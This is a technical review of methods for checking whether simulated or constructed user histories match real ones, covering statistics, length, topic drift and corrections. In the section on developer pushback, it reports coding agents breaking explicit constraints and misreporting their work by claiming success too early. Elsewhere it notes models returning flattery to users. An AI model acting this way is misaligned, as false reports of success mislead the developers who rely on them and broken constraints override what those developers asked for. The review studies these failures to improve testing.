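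Testers can apply the same logic to distances by repeatedly resampling both sets, recomputing the distance each time, and declaring a match only if 95% of the results fall below the margin. Sampling noise increases most distances, so this procedure tends to miss real matches when samples are small.

Testers must fix the margin before they see the results, since they could otherwise choose one that the data satisfy. They can derive it from the largest error in the failure rate that they would accept. If that is 2 percentage points, and failure probabilities differ by at most 30 points between kinds of state, a total variation distance of up to $0.02/0.30 \approx 0.07$ keeps the error within that limit. Testers can also base the margin on the difference between real records from two periods, though a product's users can change enough between the periods to change its failure rate too.

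### Counting the evidence correctly

All these tests assume independent observations, but turns within one history are not independent. A person who writes short messages or often changes the subject tends to do so throughout. Testers who treat each turn as an independent observation greatly overstate the precision of their results.

For an average over $N$ histories of $T$ turns each, the effective number of independent turns is

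$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{NT}{1+(T-1)\rho},$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between two turns from the same history. With 100 histories of 50 turns and $\rho = 0.1$, the denominator is 5.9, so 5,000 turns carry the information of about 850 independent ones. Lengthening the histories barely helps. At 200 turns each, the effective number rises only to about 960, and it can never exceed $N/\rho = 1{,}000$. More histories would help much more.

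This changes which differences look significant. With 5,000 turns per side treated as independent, the Kolmogorov-Smirnov threshold is 0.027. With 850 per side, it is about 0.066, so a gap of 0.04 would look significant only in the first analysis.

Testers can avoid estimating $\rho$ by resampling whole histories. They draw 100 histories with replacement, keep every turn in each, recompute the distance, and repeat. If the reference sample contains several conversations from one person, they should resample people instead, and should also split the sample into halves by person. They can estimate the distance that chance alone would produce by shuffling the labels "real" and "constructed" among people, never among turns.

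Constructed histories need the same care. The thousands of logged actions in *DynamicMem* belong to only ten invented users, so the sample size for most comparisons of users is much closer to ten. If one model wrote every history from one prompt, adding more histories gives more precise estimates for only that model and prompt.

### Testing many features

Testers who compare 20 independent features at the 5% level have a 64% chance of at least one false alarm when both sets come from the same distribution. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of tests, or 0.25% per feature here. With 50 histories per side, the correction raises the Kolmogorov-Smirnov threshold from 0.27 to about 0.37, so the test misses even more real differences.

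When the purpose is to find what to fix, the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure is usually better. It sorts the $K$ p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest rank $i$ at which $p_{(i)} \le 0.05\,i/K$, and reports the features up to that rank. On average, no more than 5% of the reported differences will be false alarms, provided the tests are independent or positively related.

Equivalence tests raise the opposite problem. A claim that all 20 features match needs no correction for multiple testing, because every test must succeed, but this also makes the claim hard to confirm even when it is true. If each test has an 80% chance of confirming a true match and the features are independent, all 20 will succeed only about 1% of the time. Testers may be tempted to report only the features that passed, which does require a correction. It is better to choose in advance a few features that are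 likely to affect the system's behavior.

### How far simulated users are from real ones

*Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (Mehri, Laban and colleagues, 2026) is the most thorough application of clustering to conversations. It compares real users' short chats with those of user simulators, starting from 5,000 coding and 5,000 writing conversations in WildChat. A model extracted the user's goal from each conversation, and 24 simulators then pursued the same goals in new conversations with an AI assistant. Seven simulators were closed commercial models, 15 were open models, and two were specially trained to imitate users.

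A language model then described the user's behavior in each conversation under six headings, or facets:

- what the user asks for and how completely they specify it
- how they respond to the assistant's answers
- what background they give, and when
- their style, including tone, length and politeness
- the function of each message under DAMSL, a detailed scheme for labeling dialogue
- the function of each message under simpler labels adapted from the SGD dialogue dataset, such as "inform" or "request"

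Mehri and colleagues instructed the model to leave the subject matter out of its descriptions of the first four facets. They joined the six descriptions, embedded the combined text, sorted the embeddings into 500 clusters and computed the divergences. As a baseline, they matched each real conversation with one in which a different real user had a similar goal.

On coding, the baseline Jensen-Shannon divergence between real users was 0.028. The best simulators, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and the specially trained humanlm-opinion, scored about 0.25, and the worst scored 0.61. On writing, the baseline was 0.020 and the simulators were further from it. UserLM-8b did best at 0.41, though its training data overlapped with the test conversations, and the best simulator without that advantage scored 0.47. Chance alone should produce about 0.025 with these sample sizes, so the baseline seems to be almost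 entirely sampling noise, while the simulators' scores are far above it.

The size of the gap depends on the facet. These are the Jensen-Shannon divergences on coding:

| Facet | Real users | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | UserLM-8b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requests | 0.039 | 0.163 | 0.126 | 0.229 |
| Responses | 0.032 | 0.302 | 0.279 | 0.408 |
| Background given | 0.029 | 0.222 | 0.202 | 0.242 |
| Style | 0.028 | 0.417 | 0.550 | 0.356 |
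| DAMSL labels | 0.026 | 0.429 | 0.425 | 0.431 |
| SGD labels | 0.321 | 0.627 | 0.676 | 0.505 |
| All six together | 0.028 | 0.248 | 0.246 | 0.349 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro came closest to matching what users ask for, but its style was far off. Although every simulator was instructed that people make typos and are too lazy to type much, the clusters Gemini mostly missed contained terse, commanding messages, while those it overproduced were full of thanks, greetings and friendliness. The SGD figures are much less reliable than the others because even real users scored 0.321 against each other on that facet.

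Simulators often resembled one another more than they resembled people. In 30% of comparisons between two simulators, the divergence was below 0.10. Repeating a test with a second simulator may therefore reproduce the first one's errors. Mixing conversations from Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 reduced the coding divergence only to 0.226.

The result also depends heavily on what testers embed. When Mehri and colleagues embedded the raw conversations instead of the descriptions, GPT-5.4's divergence on coding fell from 0.248 to 0.054. Claude Haiku 4.5's fell from 0.427 to 0.042, so it now appeared closer to real users than GPT-5.4, even though its behavior was further from theirs. This is probably because each simulator was given its goal from a real conversation, so the subject matter matched by design, and subject matter dominates an embedding of raw text. Synthetic histories built from real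 topics would also appear closer to real ones than their behavior justifies. The effect was weaker on writing, where raw-text divergences were between 0.28 and 0.43.

Several checks support the method. Fifteen people each saw 25 sets of three descriptions, two from the same cluster and one from another, and picked the odd one out 87% of the time. The ranking of simulators hardly changed when the number of clusters varied from 50 to 2,000 or with other clustering algorithms, and it was fairly stable across three embedding models.

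The sizes of the gaps are less certain than the ranking. The assistant was ChatGPT in the real conversations and a Qwen model in the simulated ones. People adapt to the assistant they are using, so some of the measured gap may come from the change of assistant, which the real-user baseline doesn't include. The published KL figures also look too small. The Jensen-Shannon divergence cannot exceed a quarter of the sum of the two KL divergences. For GPT-5.4 on coding, the KL divergences are 0.261 and 0.265, so the Jensen-Shannon divergence should be at most 0.13, but the reported value is 0.248. The smoothing that keeps KL finite probably accounts for this, since it makes the two distributions more similar.

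### Comparing the work of agents

Agent histories contain tool calls and finished work as well as conversation. *ESDAE*, a framework for checking synthetic data used in agent tests, therefore divides its measures into four categories: (1) the user's instructions and the agent's intermediate responses, (2) tool calls, (3) final outputs, and (4) how agents perform when they attempt the tasks (downstream evaluation). *ESDAE*'s main finding is that no single measure is enough.

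Detailed results appear in *SynAE* (Wang, Maddi and colleagues, 2026), which has the same four categories and an almost identical abstract. It compares instructions and responses using measures that include Wasserstein distances between message lengths and total variation distances between topics. It compares tool calls by how often agents use each tool and which tool follows which, and outputs by how many have a close neighbor in the other set. Its downstream evaluation runs the same agents on real and synthetic tasks and compares their success rates and ranking. The "real" data were three public benchmarks of 200 to 260 tasks each, so the results show how the measures behave but reveal little about deployment.

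Wang and colleagues damaged the data in known ways to see which measures would detect the damage. In one experiment they replaced the instructions in a 200-task benchmark with 200 copies of a single real example. Precision, the share of synthetic items close to a real one, was 1.0, but recall, the share of real items close to a synthetic one, was 0.005. A tester who checked only precision would have approved this set.

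Simple measures were misleading in another experiment, in which a model wrote new conversations after seeing zero to five real examples. With more examples, the conversations' vocabulary, word frequencies and lengths became closer to those of the real data. But when the model saw the same examples every time, the mismatch in features such as city and type of attraction rose from 0.65 with one example to 0.88 with five.

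The most important result for testers is that raising the temperature, a setting that controls randomness, moved agents' results on synthetic tasks further from their results on real ones. When the same model wrote tasks at a temperature of 0.5 instead of 0.1, precision, recall and the match in cities and tool sequences all improved slightly. But one agent succeeded on 96% of the real tasks, 64% of the synthetic tasks written at 0.1 and 30% of those written at 0.5. The other measures did not detect this, and testers can run agents on both real and synthetic tasks only when they have real tasks that they are free to use.

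## Do constructed histories match real ones in length and changes of topic?

Generated conversations sometimes have about as many turns as real ones but can still contain many times as many words. There is much less evidence on changes of topic, and none from months of real assistant use. Most of the comparisons below concern short chats. The longer records come from web browsing and people messaging each other.

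### Four units of length

Testers can measure a history's length in tokens, turns, sessions or elapsed time, and each matters for a different reason. The number of tokens determines how full the context window is and when compaction begins. More turns give the user more chances to correct the system or change the subject. With more sessions, the system has to restart from its notes more often, and as more time passes, more of its stored facts go out of date.

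How closely a constructed set matches real conversations in length can depend on the unit of measurement. For *REALTALK*, Lee, Maharana and colleagues (2025) collected ten conversations between pairs of young Americans who messaged each other for 16 to 21 days, and compared them with the generated conversations in the LoCoMo benchmark. The real conversations averaged 22 sessions, 894 turns and 17,110 tokens. LoCoMo's averaged 27 sessions, 588 turns and 13,377 tokens, with about half as many turns per session. In the real conversations, people sent an average of 2.31 messages in a row before their partner replied, so 894 turns are about 2,070 messages.

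Elapsed time is easy to get wrong because generated text has no natural pace. In the real conversations, the median reply took 2.2 minutes and the mean was 21 minutes, with gaps of up to 28 hours. *PERSONATRAIL* (Yang, Ki and colleagues, 2026) used an AI agent to build browsing histories on live websites, then invented the timestamps, with random gaps of 3 to 15 seconds between actions. A session with the benchmark's median of nine events can therefore last at most two minutes.

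### What a cap removes

Real deployment data usually contains many short histories and a few very long ones. In the earlier example, the four real histories have 50, 100, 200 and 450 turns. A cap of 200 turns shortens only the longest, but it removes 250 of the 800 turns, or 31% of the states in which the system had to respond. All of the removed states come late in a long history, and these are the states a long-run test is meant to examine.

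In general, if $L$ is the length of a history, a turn picked at random belongs to a history with an average length of

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[L^2]}{\mathbb{E}[L]} = \mathbb{E}[L] + \frac{\mathrm{Var}(L)}{\mathbb{E}[L]}.$$

In the example this is 319 turns, although the average history has 200. A test set in which every history has exactly 200 turns has no variance in length, so both figures are 200.

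Generated histories often have a length cap. Yang and colleagues stopped their agent after 30 steps per task. In *Screen Before You Serve*, Alcobaça, Rossell and colleagues (2026) tested simulators for the bank Nubank, one of which stops once the customer has sent ten messages. A cap often produces a spike of histories at exactly the limit. Testers should report how many constructed histories reach the limit and how many real ones go past it.

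A token budget removes more turns from people who paste in documents or ask for long answers, because 100,000 tokens can hold 1,000 exchanges of 100 tokens each but only 100 exchanges of 1,000 tokens. Compaction differs because the product also compacts real histories. Testers should apply the product's own compaction to the constructed histories and compare the results with real states at the same stage.

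Giving each simulated conversation a length drawn from real records can distort a test, because length depends partly on how well the original system worked. Tennenholtz, Meshi and colleagues (2026) prove in *Controllable User Simulation* that a simulator trained on outcome labels from finished conversations can carry over the effects of the old system's behavior. In their example, an old assistant recommended two products equally often, one that users buy 20% of the time and one that they buy 80% of the time. A new assistant always recommends the second product, so its true success rate is 80%, but the simulator still produces 50%. Similarly, a simulated user with a fixed target of 20 turns may keep asking for help after a better assistant has solved the problem. The paper recommends controlling only what is settled before the conversation starts, such as the user's patience. The objection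 is weaker for a history written entirely in advance, since nothing in it responds to the tested system.

### Length and friction in short chats

Liu, Yun and colleagues made the most detailed comparison of length with realsim, a framework they introduced in *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (May 2026). They chose 1,000 real chats in which the user spent at least four turns on a single task, drawn from WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M, another public collection. The chats cover 16 domains, from travel planning to mental health. A model summarized each user's task, and seven simulators then pursued the same tasks in new conversations with GPT-4o-mini.

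One simulator, UserLM, was trained on real users' messages from WildChat. The other six are GPT-4o-mini, GPT-5.2 and Gemma 3, each prompted with either a generic persona ("a human user") or an informed persona written to suit the task. Liu and colleagues compared the users' messages on eight dimensions: length, intent, feedback, emotion, linguistic style, personal details, knowledge and writing errors.

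| User | Average turns | User's words per conversation | Words per turn | Wasserstein distance from real turn counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real people | 7.01 | 150 | 21 | – |
| UserLM | 7.43 | 90 | 12 | 1.52 |
| GPT-4o-mini, generic | 7.01 | 418 | 60 | 0.91 |
| GPT-4o-mini, informed | 6.34 | 524 | 83 | 0.70 |
| GPT-5.2, generic | 5.03 | 659 | 131 | 1.98 |
| GPT-5.2, informed | 7.01 | 2,102 | 300 | 1.23 |
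| Gemma 3, generic | 4.32 | 309 | 72 | 2.69 |
| Gemma 3, informed | 5.23 | 412 | 79 | 1.78 |

The prompted simulators wrote between 2 and 14 times as many words as real people. GPT-5.2 with an informed persona matched the real average of 7.01 turns exactly, but it wrote the most words. Its conversations also weren't longer in the same domains as people's. Across the 16 domains, the correlation between its average turn counts and the real ones was −0.28, which is indistinguishable from zero with so few domains. UserLM's correlation was 0.66.

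A more detailed persona brought the turn counts of all three prompted models closer to the real ones but moved their word counts further away. It also made the models give too many personal details, and for GPT-5.2 the total variation distance on this measure rose from 0.58 to 0.92. Testers who chose a simulator by its turn counts would therefore pick the version that is less realistic in these other ways.

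Simulated users also caused less friction. On feedback, the total variation distance from real users was 0.07 for UserLM but between 0.25 and 0.45 for the prompted simulators, which praised the assistant far more often than people did. The prompted simulators also tended to express more joy, make fewer grammatical errors and supply context that real users left out. Liu and colleagues conclude that tests with simulated users may be too optimistic. This is a plausible inference, but they compared only the users' messages and not how well the assistant performed. The evidence on complaints is weaker than the evidence on praise, because the labeling model had marked explicit negative feedback only 15 times in the 90 conversations whose labels they checked.

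Some of the differences in length come from the setup. The simulators could not end a conversation before turn 4 and had to stop after turn 10. UserLM's messages also had to contain between 3 and 25 words, as its developers recommend. Real messages averaged 21 words, so the 25-word maximum excludes the long ones and probably explains part of UserLM's low total.

These results also don't measure topic drift, because Liu and colleagues chose chats about a single task and sometimes cropped the real ones where the user changed the subject.

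### How to measure topic drift

To measure topic drift, testers first divide a history into $n$ segments, such as single turns or blocks of 500 tokens, and compute an embedding $e_t$ for each. The average distance between successive segments is

$$d = \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{t=2}^{n}\big(1-\cos(e_t,e_{t-1})\big),$$

where the cosine is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction. *ConvoDrift* (2026), a dataset about changes of tone, pairs this comparison of neighbors with two others: each turn against the first response, and the last turn against the first response. The three can disagree. A history that moves gradually from tax advice to divorce law has small steps but ends far from where it began. One that alternates between recipes and code has large steps but may end where it started.

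The second measure is the number of topic switches. Testers label each segment by topic and count how often the label changes. Automatic methods for finding topic boundaries go back at least to Hearst's 1997 work on lexical cohesion, which *Beyond Continuity* (2026) cites.

Third, testers can measure how often the user returns to an earlier topic. If a history has $S$ switches and $K$ distinct topics, then $K-1$ of the switches introduce a new topic and the rest are returns. The return rate is therefore

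$$r = 1 - \frac{K-1}{S}.$$

For example, the sequence tax, tax, recipes, tax, travel, tax has four switches and three topics, so half of its switches are returns to an earlier topic. Returns matter in a memory test because the system has to recover what the user said about the topic earlier. A constructed history with a realistic number of switches but no returns would rarely test this.

### Why drift scores can mislead

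Length affects all of these measures. A longer history has room for more topic switches, and its return rate tends to rise because there are more earlier topics to return to. Length can also distort other comparisons. In *ToolTurns* (2026), a judge model gave simulated users an average quality score of 0.851 and real reference conversations 0.772. *ToolTurns* attributes part of the gap to the simulated conversations being longer, since the scoring rewards follow-up questions. On the two qualities least affected by length, the scores differed by only 0.01 to 0.03.

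Segment size matters because short texts have noisy embeddings. Suppose, as a simplification, that a segment's embedding is the average of its words' embeddings, and that each word adds independent noise with variance $\sigma^2$. Two segments of $w$ words on the same topic then have an expected squared distance of $2\sigma^2/w$. Real users write 21 words per turn and GPT-5.2 with an informed persona writes 300, so this distance is about 14 times as large for real users, even if nobody changes the subject.

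One possible correction is to divide each step by the amount of text. *The Autocorrelation Blind Spot* (2026) defines one such measure, movement per 100 tokens. But the distance between two unit-length embeddings can't exceed 2, however long the texts are, so this correction can make wordy histories look steadier than they are.

The choice of embedding model also affects the result. Models differ in how far apart they place unrelated texts, so a distance of 0.4 from one model is not comparable with 0.4 from another. Embeddings reflect style as well as subject, so a shift from full sentences to typos may look like a change of topic. Testers should use the same model for the constructed and real histories and check that the result holds with a second model.

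Testers can best address the length problem by comparing drift at equal length. They can take the first 50 turns of every history that has at least 50, then repeat the comparison at 100 and 200 turns. They should also compare equal numbers of tokens, divided into segments of equal size, because 50 turns from a wordy simulator may contain many times more text than 50 real turns. A difference that appears in both the turn and token comparisons is unlikely to be an effect of length. People who reach 200 turns may differ from those who stop at 50, so each comparison describes only the histories long enough to be included.

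### What existing comparisons show about topics

Browsing histories provide the closest match so far. Yang and colleagues compared their generated sessions with 443,652 real sessions from online shoppers. The median generated session had 9 events, and the middle half had 5 to 16. The median real session had 8, and the middle half had 4 to 18. About 73% of generated sessions returned to a page already seen, compared with 71% of real ones. Over whole histories, 68.2% of generated page visits were revisits, which is within the 58% to 81% that earlier studies found for people.

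This is weaker evidence than it looks. Yang and colleagues excluded one-click visits from the real data, although they note that real traffic contains many. The real sessions came only from shopping, whereas the benchmark covers 23 kinds of website. The middle half of the distribution excludes the longest sessions, which the 30-step limit cuts off. The range of 58% to 81% is wide and comes from studies published between 1997 and 2008. The construction method also encourages revisits, because it gives each invented user the same kind of task on the same site five to eight times, with the same preference. The match therefore shows that the overall amount of repetition is plausible, but not that the invented users return to old interests when and as often as real people do.

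*Why Synthetic Isn't Real Yet* (Devanathan, Nathan and Kumar, 2025) compared real and generated contact-center calls on 18 metrics, including emotion, repetition, hesitations and whether the call reached a solution. None of them counts topic switches. The closest is "discourse flow", which a model judges. Giving the generator the order of topics from each real call was not enough to make calls written in a single pass flow realistically. Their Jensen-Shannon divergence from real calls on this metric was 0.43 in English, 0.37 in Spanish and 0.44 in French. A second stage extended each call piece by piece toward a realistic number of turns and added hesitations and transcription errors, which reduced the divergence to between 0.07 and 0.09 in all three languages. The test set had only 50 calls per language, and no method did best on every metric.

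*REALTALK* has the longest real conversations of any of these comparisons, but they are between people, and the researchers partly determined their length by requiring participants to send at least 50 messages a day and setting a target of 16,000 words, which eight of the ten pairs reached. Lee and colleagues report that the pairs revisited topics six to eight times, but they give no matching figure for LoCoMo. They compare the two datasets on emotion instead. Real speakers expressed a wider range of emotions and differed more from one another, while the generated speakers were excessively empathetic. Intimacy built up gradually in the real conversations but often started high in the generated ones. A constructed history could therefore have the right topics in the right order and still progress unrealistically.

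*PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared how widely real people and their simulated counterparts range across subjects. In the experiment, 530 people from 52 countries talked to AI models in four settings: an open choice of subject, personal values, a controversial issue and emotional wellbeing. GPT-4o then played each person, using a profile from an earlier study. A real person's conversations differed more between settings than those of the simulated counterpart. Real people also differed from one another far more than their counterparts did, with a Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic above 0.90 in every setting. GPT-4o tended to raise perennial debates such as universal basic income and remote work, while only real people raised abortion or news from after the model's training data ended. Style may explain some of the gap in how much conversations differed, since people wrote short,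 informal fragments and GPT-4o wrote polished paragraphs, but it less easily explains the difference in subjects.

Simulators trained on real messages can wander off task more than real users do. *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* (2026) compared conversations of at most six turns and counted user turns that did nothing to advance the task. These made up 6.9% of real turns but between 18.6% and 50.5% for most of the trained simulators. Testers who switch from a prompted simulator, which wanders too little, to a trained one may therefore get too much wandering.

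### Whether generated conversations settle into patterns

A long constructed history might also drift toward the habits of the model that wrote it, so that histories about different people and subjects become more alike as they go on. Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, looked for such patterns in 20-turn debates on 20 controversial topics, held either between two copies of the same model or between different models. They embedded every response and subtracted the average embedding for its topic, which leaves mainly differences in style.

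Copies of the same model started from similar positions and moved toward an end region characteristic of that model. The same happened when the speakers had no assigned side, and repeated runs ended in similar regions. Claude Haiku, for example, increasingly drew its partners into commenting on the conversation itself. When two different models debated, their final responses were on average 24% closer together than when each debated a copy of itself.

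One of the paper's statistics is weaker than it seems. The separation score divides the average squared distance between two models' final responses by the spread $W_A$ of the first model's own responses. Ko and Geiping interpret any value above 1 as separation. But if $\mu_A$ and $\mu_B$ are the averages of the two sets, the score equals

$$\frac{W_A + W_B + \|\mu_A-\mu_B\|^2}{W_A},$$

which can't be less than 1 and would be 2 for two identical sets. Four of the eight models scored below 2. The repeated runs and the differences in behavior are better evidence that the patterns exist.

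These debates had no human participants, so they can't show whether real conversations settle in the same way. In the spoken conversations of *The AI's Poker Face* (2026), users moved further from the opening context than the model did, which suggests that people add variety. A history may lose much of that movement if a model writes both sides.

Simulating users can also change how one speaker influences the other. In the real conversations that Kirk and colleagues studied, a more flattering message from the user tended to precede a more flattering reply from the model, and vice versa, so flattery could build up. With simulated users, a more flattering message tended to precede a less flattering reply. Kirk and colleagues tested only short conversations, but over hundreds of turns even a small difference of this kind could produce a very different history.

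No published study seems to have measured topic drift over months of real assistant use, or compared it with drift in constructed histories. *ContextEcho* (2026) examines 57 long coding sessions, but it measures changes in the assistant's persona rather than in topic. The ChatGPT histories that Karnam and colleagues collected would be long enough to study topic drift. Testers could subtract the average embedding for each topic, take the last 20 turns of equally long real and constructed histories, and check whether the constructed endings are more similar to one another than the real ones are. They should run the same check on the first 20 turns, because histories from a single generator may be too similar from the start.

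## Do they contain as many errors and corrections as real ones?

Constructed long-run states probably contain fewer errors and corrections than real ones, although no published study seems to have compared the two directly. The real figures below come mostly from coding sessions, and the comparisons with simulated users come from short chats, role-played customer service and replayed work sessions. AI agents tend to fail less often with simulated users than with people, and simulated users can object at the wrong moments even when they object about as often as real users do.

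### What to count

A history can contain mistakes by the system, mistakes by the user, corrections, and mistakes that nobody noticed. Testers should count these separately because they can affect the system differently. A correction shows the system what the user wants, while an unnoticed mistake stays in the context as if it were true. Potts and Sudhof (2026), in *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions*, call a failure visible if the user reacts to it, for instance by correcting the AI or repeating the request, and invisible if the output was wrong but the user did not react, or even thanked the AI.

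It can be hard to tell who made a mistake. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a customer-service agent as retrieving the wrong flight reservation, but in the printed dialogue, the customer had supplied that reservation number.

Correction density is the share of user turns that correct, reject or report a failure of the system's work. It depends on how often users speak up as well as how often the system fails. Suppose the system makes $m$ mistakes over $n$ user turns. The user objects to a share $v$ of them, once each, and objects another $u$ times when the system was right. Then

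$$\text{correction density} = \frac{vm + u}{n}.$$

Two invented histories could each have 200 turns and 10 unneeded objections. In one, the system makes 40 mistakes and the user objects to half of them. In the other, it makes 20 and the user objects to all of them. Both have a correction density of 15%, but the first contains 20 uncorrected mistakes and the second contains none.

The density of corrections also depends on which model wrote the replies. Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), who built the *SWE-Together* benchmark from real coding sessions, expect stronger agents to need fewer corrections. If they are right, a reference sample from an older model would set the target density too high.

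### How often developers push back

In the SWE-chat coding logs, users pushed back in 45.7% of turns and interrupted the agent in another 4.5%. These figures cover only sessions with Claude Code. Baumann and colleagues divide pushback into three subtypes:

- A correction redirects the agent or supplies missing information. One user pointed out an available data field that the agent had overlooked.
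- A rejection refuses or undoes the work. One user reverted the agent's committed code and asked for a completely different approach.
- A failure report tells the agent that its work is broken. One agent announced a successful fix, and the user replied with a screenshot of the feature still failing.

Not all of these turns involve a mistake by the agent, because Baumann and colleagues' labeling instructions also count changes of mind as corrections, such as "on second thought, skip the tests". The researchers also instruct the labeling model to lean toward pushback when it is unsure and the message contains words like "wrong" or "broken". Rates also vary by topic, reaching 74% for work on user interfaces, so constructed histories need a realistic mix of tasks before their correction density can be usefully compared with that of real ones.

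Two people independently labeled 90 prompts as one of the three subtypes or "no pushback" and agreed on 80. Their Cohen's kappa, which discounts agreement by chance, was 0.83. They agreed on 85 when deciding only whether a prompt was pushback. The model that labeled the full dataset, chosen partly for its low cost, was less accurate, matching the final human labels on 67 of 100 prompts with four labels and on 79 with two. If the 21 errors on the two-label task are representative of the dataset, the true pushback rate could be anywhere from about 25%, if all of them were false alarms, to about 67%, if all were misses.

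Tang and colleagues counted breakdowns instead of turns. They had GPT-5.4 read 20,574 coding sessions and extract every episode in which the agent departed from what the developer asked for or meant and the developer objected. A second pass checked each episode against its quotations and kept 16,118 of 29,896. In over a third of the discarded episodes, the agent's supposed failure was not doing something that it might have done outside the chat log. Two people reviewed 200 of the remaining episodes and judged 93% genuine. They also rated how completely the method had covered 30 sessions and gave an average score of 1.77 out of 2.

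Agents broke an explicit constraint in 38% of episodes, making this the most common problem. They misread the developer's intent in 27% and misreported their own work in 23%, typically by claiming success too early. An episode could have more than one problem. Tang and colleagues traced about 15% of episodes to unclear instructions, so the developer was partly responsible for some of them. In 90.5% of episodes, the only losses were effort and trust.

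Tang and colleagues found 0.132 episodes per user turn in code editors and 0.051 in command-line tools. SWE-chat consists mainly of command-line sessions, and its early release supplied more than half of the command-line sessions in their study. Yet its pushback rate is about nine times their command-line episode rate. The definitions probably explain most of this gap, since one episode can include several complaints, and a change of mind counts as pushback but not as a breakdown. A 200-turn history at these rates would contain about 91 turns of pushback and about 10 episodes. Testers therefore need to apply the same definition and procedure to real and constructed histories, rather than compare their own count with a published rate.

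Neither study can count mistakes that developers fixed without mentioning them. The counts therefore probably miss more small coding errors, which are easy to repair by hand, than broken constraints, which tend to provoke a complaint. Between February 2025 and April 2026, episodes per turn fell, but broken constraints and inaccurate self-reports made up a growing share of them.

### Why the average is not enough

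Two 200-turn histories can each contain 20 corrections but distribute them differently. One might space them evenly, while the other has them all in the last 20 turns, as the user and the assistant struggle with a single bug. A test that starts from the second history begins in the middle of a failure. If the same struggle had come at the start, compaction might have reduced it to one line of a summary. Testers can compare timing by dividing each history into tenths and computing the number of corrections per turn in each tenth.

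Testers can measure clustering by comparing how often a correction follows another correction with how often one follows an ordinary turn. Tang and colleagues made a similar comparison between neighboring sessions in the same code repository. After a session with at least one episode, the next session had one 51.9% of the time, compared with 33.6% after a session without any. If testers generate every session independently from the same prompt, these two rates should be about equal. Some of the gap in the real data probably arises because difficult projects have trouble throughout. Specific problems also recur. Among neighboring sessions that both had episodes, malformed commands carried over 4.1 times as often as chance would predict.

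A constructed history also needs realistic endings to its problems, and it would be much tidier than real data if every complaint led to an apology, a fix and a thank-you. *A paradox of AI fluency* (2026) reproduces Potts and Sudhof's definitions of several bad endings, including repetitive loops, partial recoveries and users who leave without saying that anything went wrong. In Tang and colleagues' data, only 9.3% of episodes had a visible resolution. The others may have ended well or badly, since people are more likely to report a failure than to confirm a success. Of the visible resolutions, 91.5% came after the developer pushed back, 5.5% from the developer taking over and 3.0% from the agent correcting itself.

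### Simulated customers make agents more successful

Zhou and colleagues recruited 451 people to play customers in τ-bench, a benchmark of airline and retail customer service. They collected three conversations for each of 165 tasks, then had 31 simulators attempt the same tasks with the same agent, GPT-5.2. The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people. It did better with most of the general-purpose simulators, reaching 77.8% with the most favorable one. With that simulator it failed about two fifths less often than with people, so a history generated this way would contain too few failures for the user to complain about. The agent succeeded less often with four simulators trained specially to imitate people than it did with real people. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the simulators' difficulty following the task instructions rather than to greater realism.

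A conversation counts as successful here if the final database matched the expected one, but human customers considered the task successful in 70.6% of the conversations that failed this check. The difference between people's and simulators' success rates is more informative than either rate alone, because both groups attempted the same tasks under the same check.

Simulated customers also reacted more politely. Where people wrote messages such as "This is ridiculous", simulators often suggested another approach. GPT-4o suggested one in 19.1% of turns and people in 8.4%, but GPT-5-mini did so less often than people on a subset of 50 tasks. Zhou and colleagues searched all user turns for certain words and phrases, so these rates don't measure how users respond to an actual error.

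The simulators' ratings were too favorable as well. Rating the same conversations as the human participants, GPT-5.1 scored the agent's human-likeness 1.11 points higher on a three-point scale and also gave higher scores for willingness to use the agent again. It was slightly harsher than people on whether the agent had completed the task, so the abstract's description of simulated feedback as "uniformly more positive" fits only the ratings of the experience. The favorable ratings are consistent with realsim's finding of too little friction in short chats.

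Zhou and colleagues told GPT-5-mini to push back and show frustration after errors, among other things, but this did not solve the problem. On the 50 tasks, the share of turns with emotional language fell from 1.3%, the human rate, to 0.7%. The simulator's overall similarity to people also fell, from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100.

### When simulated users object

A simulator can push back at a plausible rate but not for the reasons real users do. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (Huang, 2026) selected WildChat conversations in which the assistant had clearly disagreed or agreed with a position the user had stated, then had simulators write the user's next message. Real users who replied pushed back 20.5% of the time after disagreement and 8.2% after agreement. GPT-6 Luna, the study's main simulator, pushed back 27.1% of the time in both cases.

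Luna responded mainly to whether the assistant was right. When the assistant disagreed with the user, Luna objected 21% of the time if a judge model considered the assistant correct and 49% if not. Real users did so 19% and 24% of the time. Histories generated with Luna would therefore contain too few assistant mistakes that go unchallenged. They may also contain too few user mistakes. Huang had a model examine 20 conversations in which the assistant had endorsed a claim judged to be wrong. In 10 of them, Luna corrected the claim its character was supposed to believe, which none of the real users did.

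Showing Luna examples of real replies brought its overall objection rate closer to the human rate, but it still objected about equally often whether the assistant had agreed or disagreed. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 objected more often after the assistant disagreed, much as people do, but their rates in those cases were far too high, at 50% and 43%. Testers therefore can't assume that a simulator will object too rarely.

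The result for Luna depends on what counts as pushback. After disagreement, Luna said in 21% of its replies that the assistant had misread the request, often starting with "I meant". If testers count all such replies as pushback, Luna and real users no longer differ in how they respond to disagreement.

To check whether corrections follow errors, testers can compute

$$\Delta = \Pr(\text{negative reply} \mid \text{error}) - \Pr(\text{negative reply} \mid \text{no error})$$

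for real and simulated users and compare the two values. A separate team, Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, use this measure in a set of tests for simulators. To see what such tests can detect, they planted ten faults in a simulator, including an instruction to approve broken work. The behavioral index adapted from *Mind the Sim2Real Gap* detected none of the ten. Their own set of tests detected all ten, but $\Delta$ did not catch the approval of broken work. By this measure, the faulty conversations looked closer to real ones than the unaltered simulations did in about 88% of comparisons. Comparing how often users sent each type of message did reveal the fault, but only reliably when every conversation in the set had it. At 50%, none of the team's measures of whole populations could identify the faulty set.

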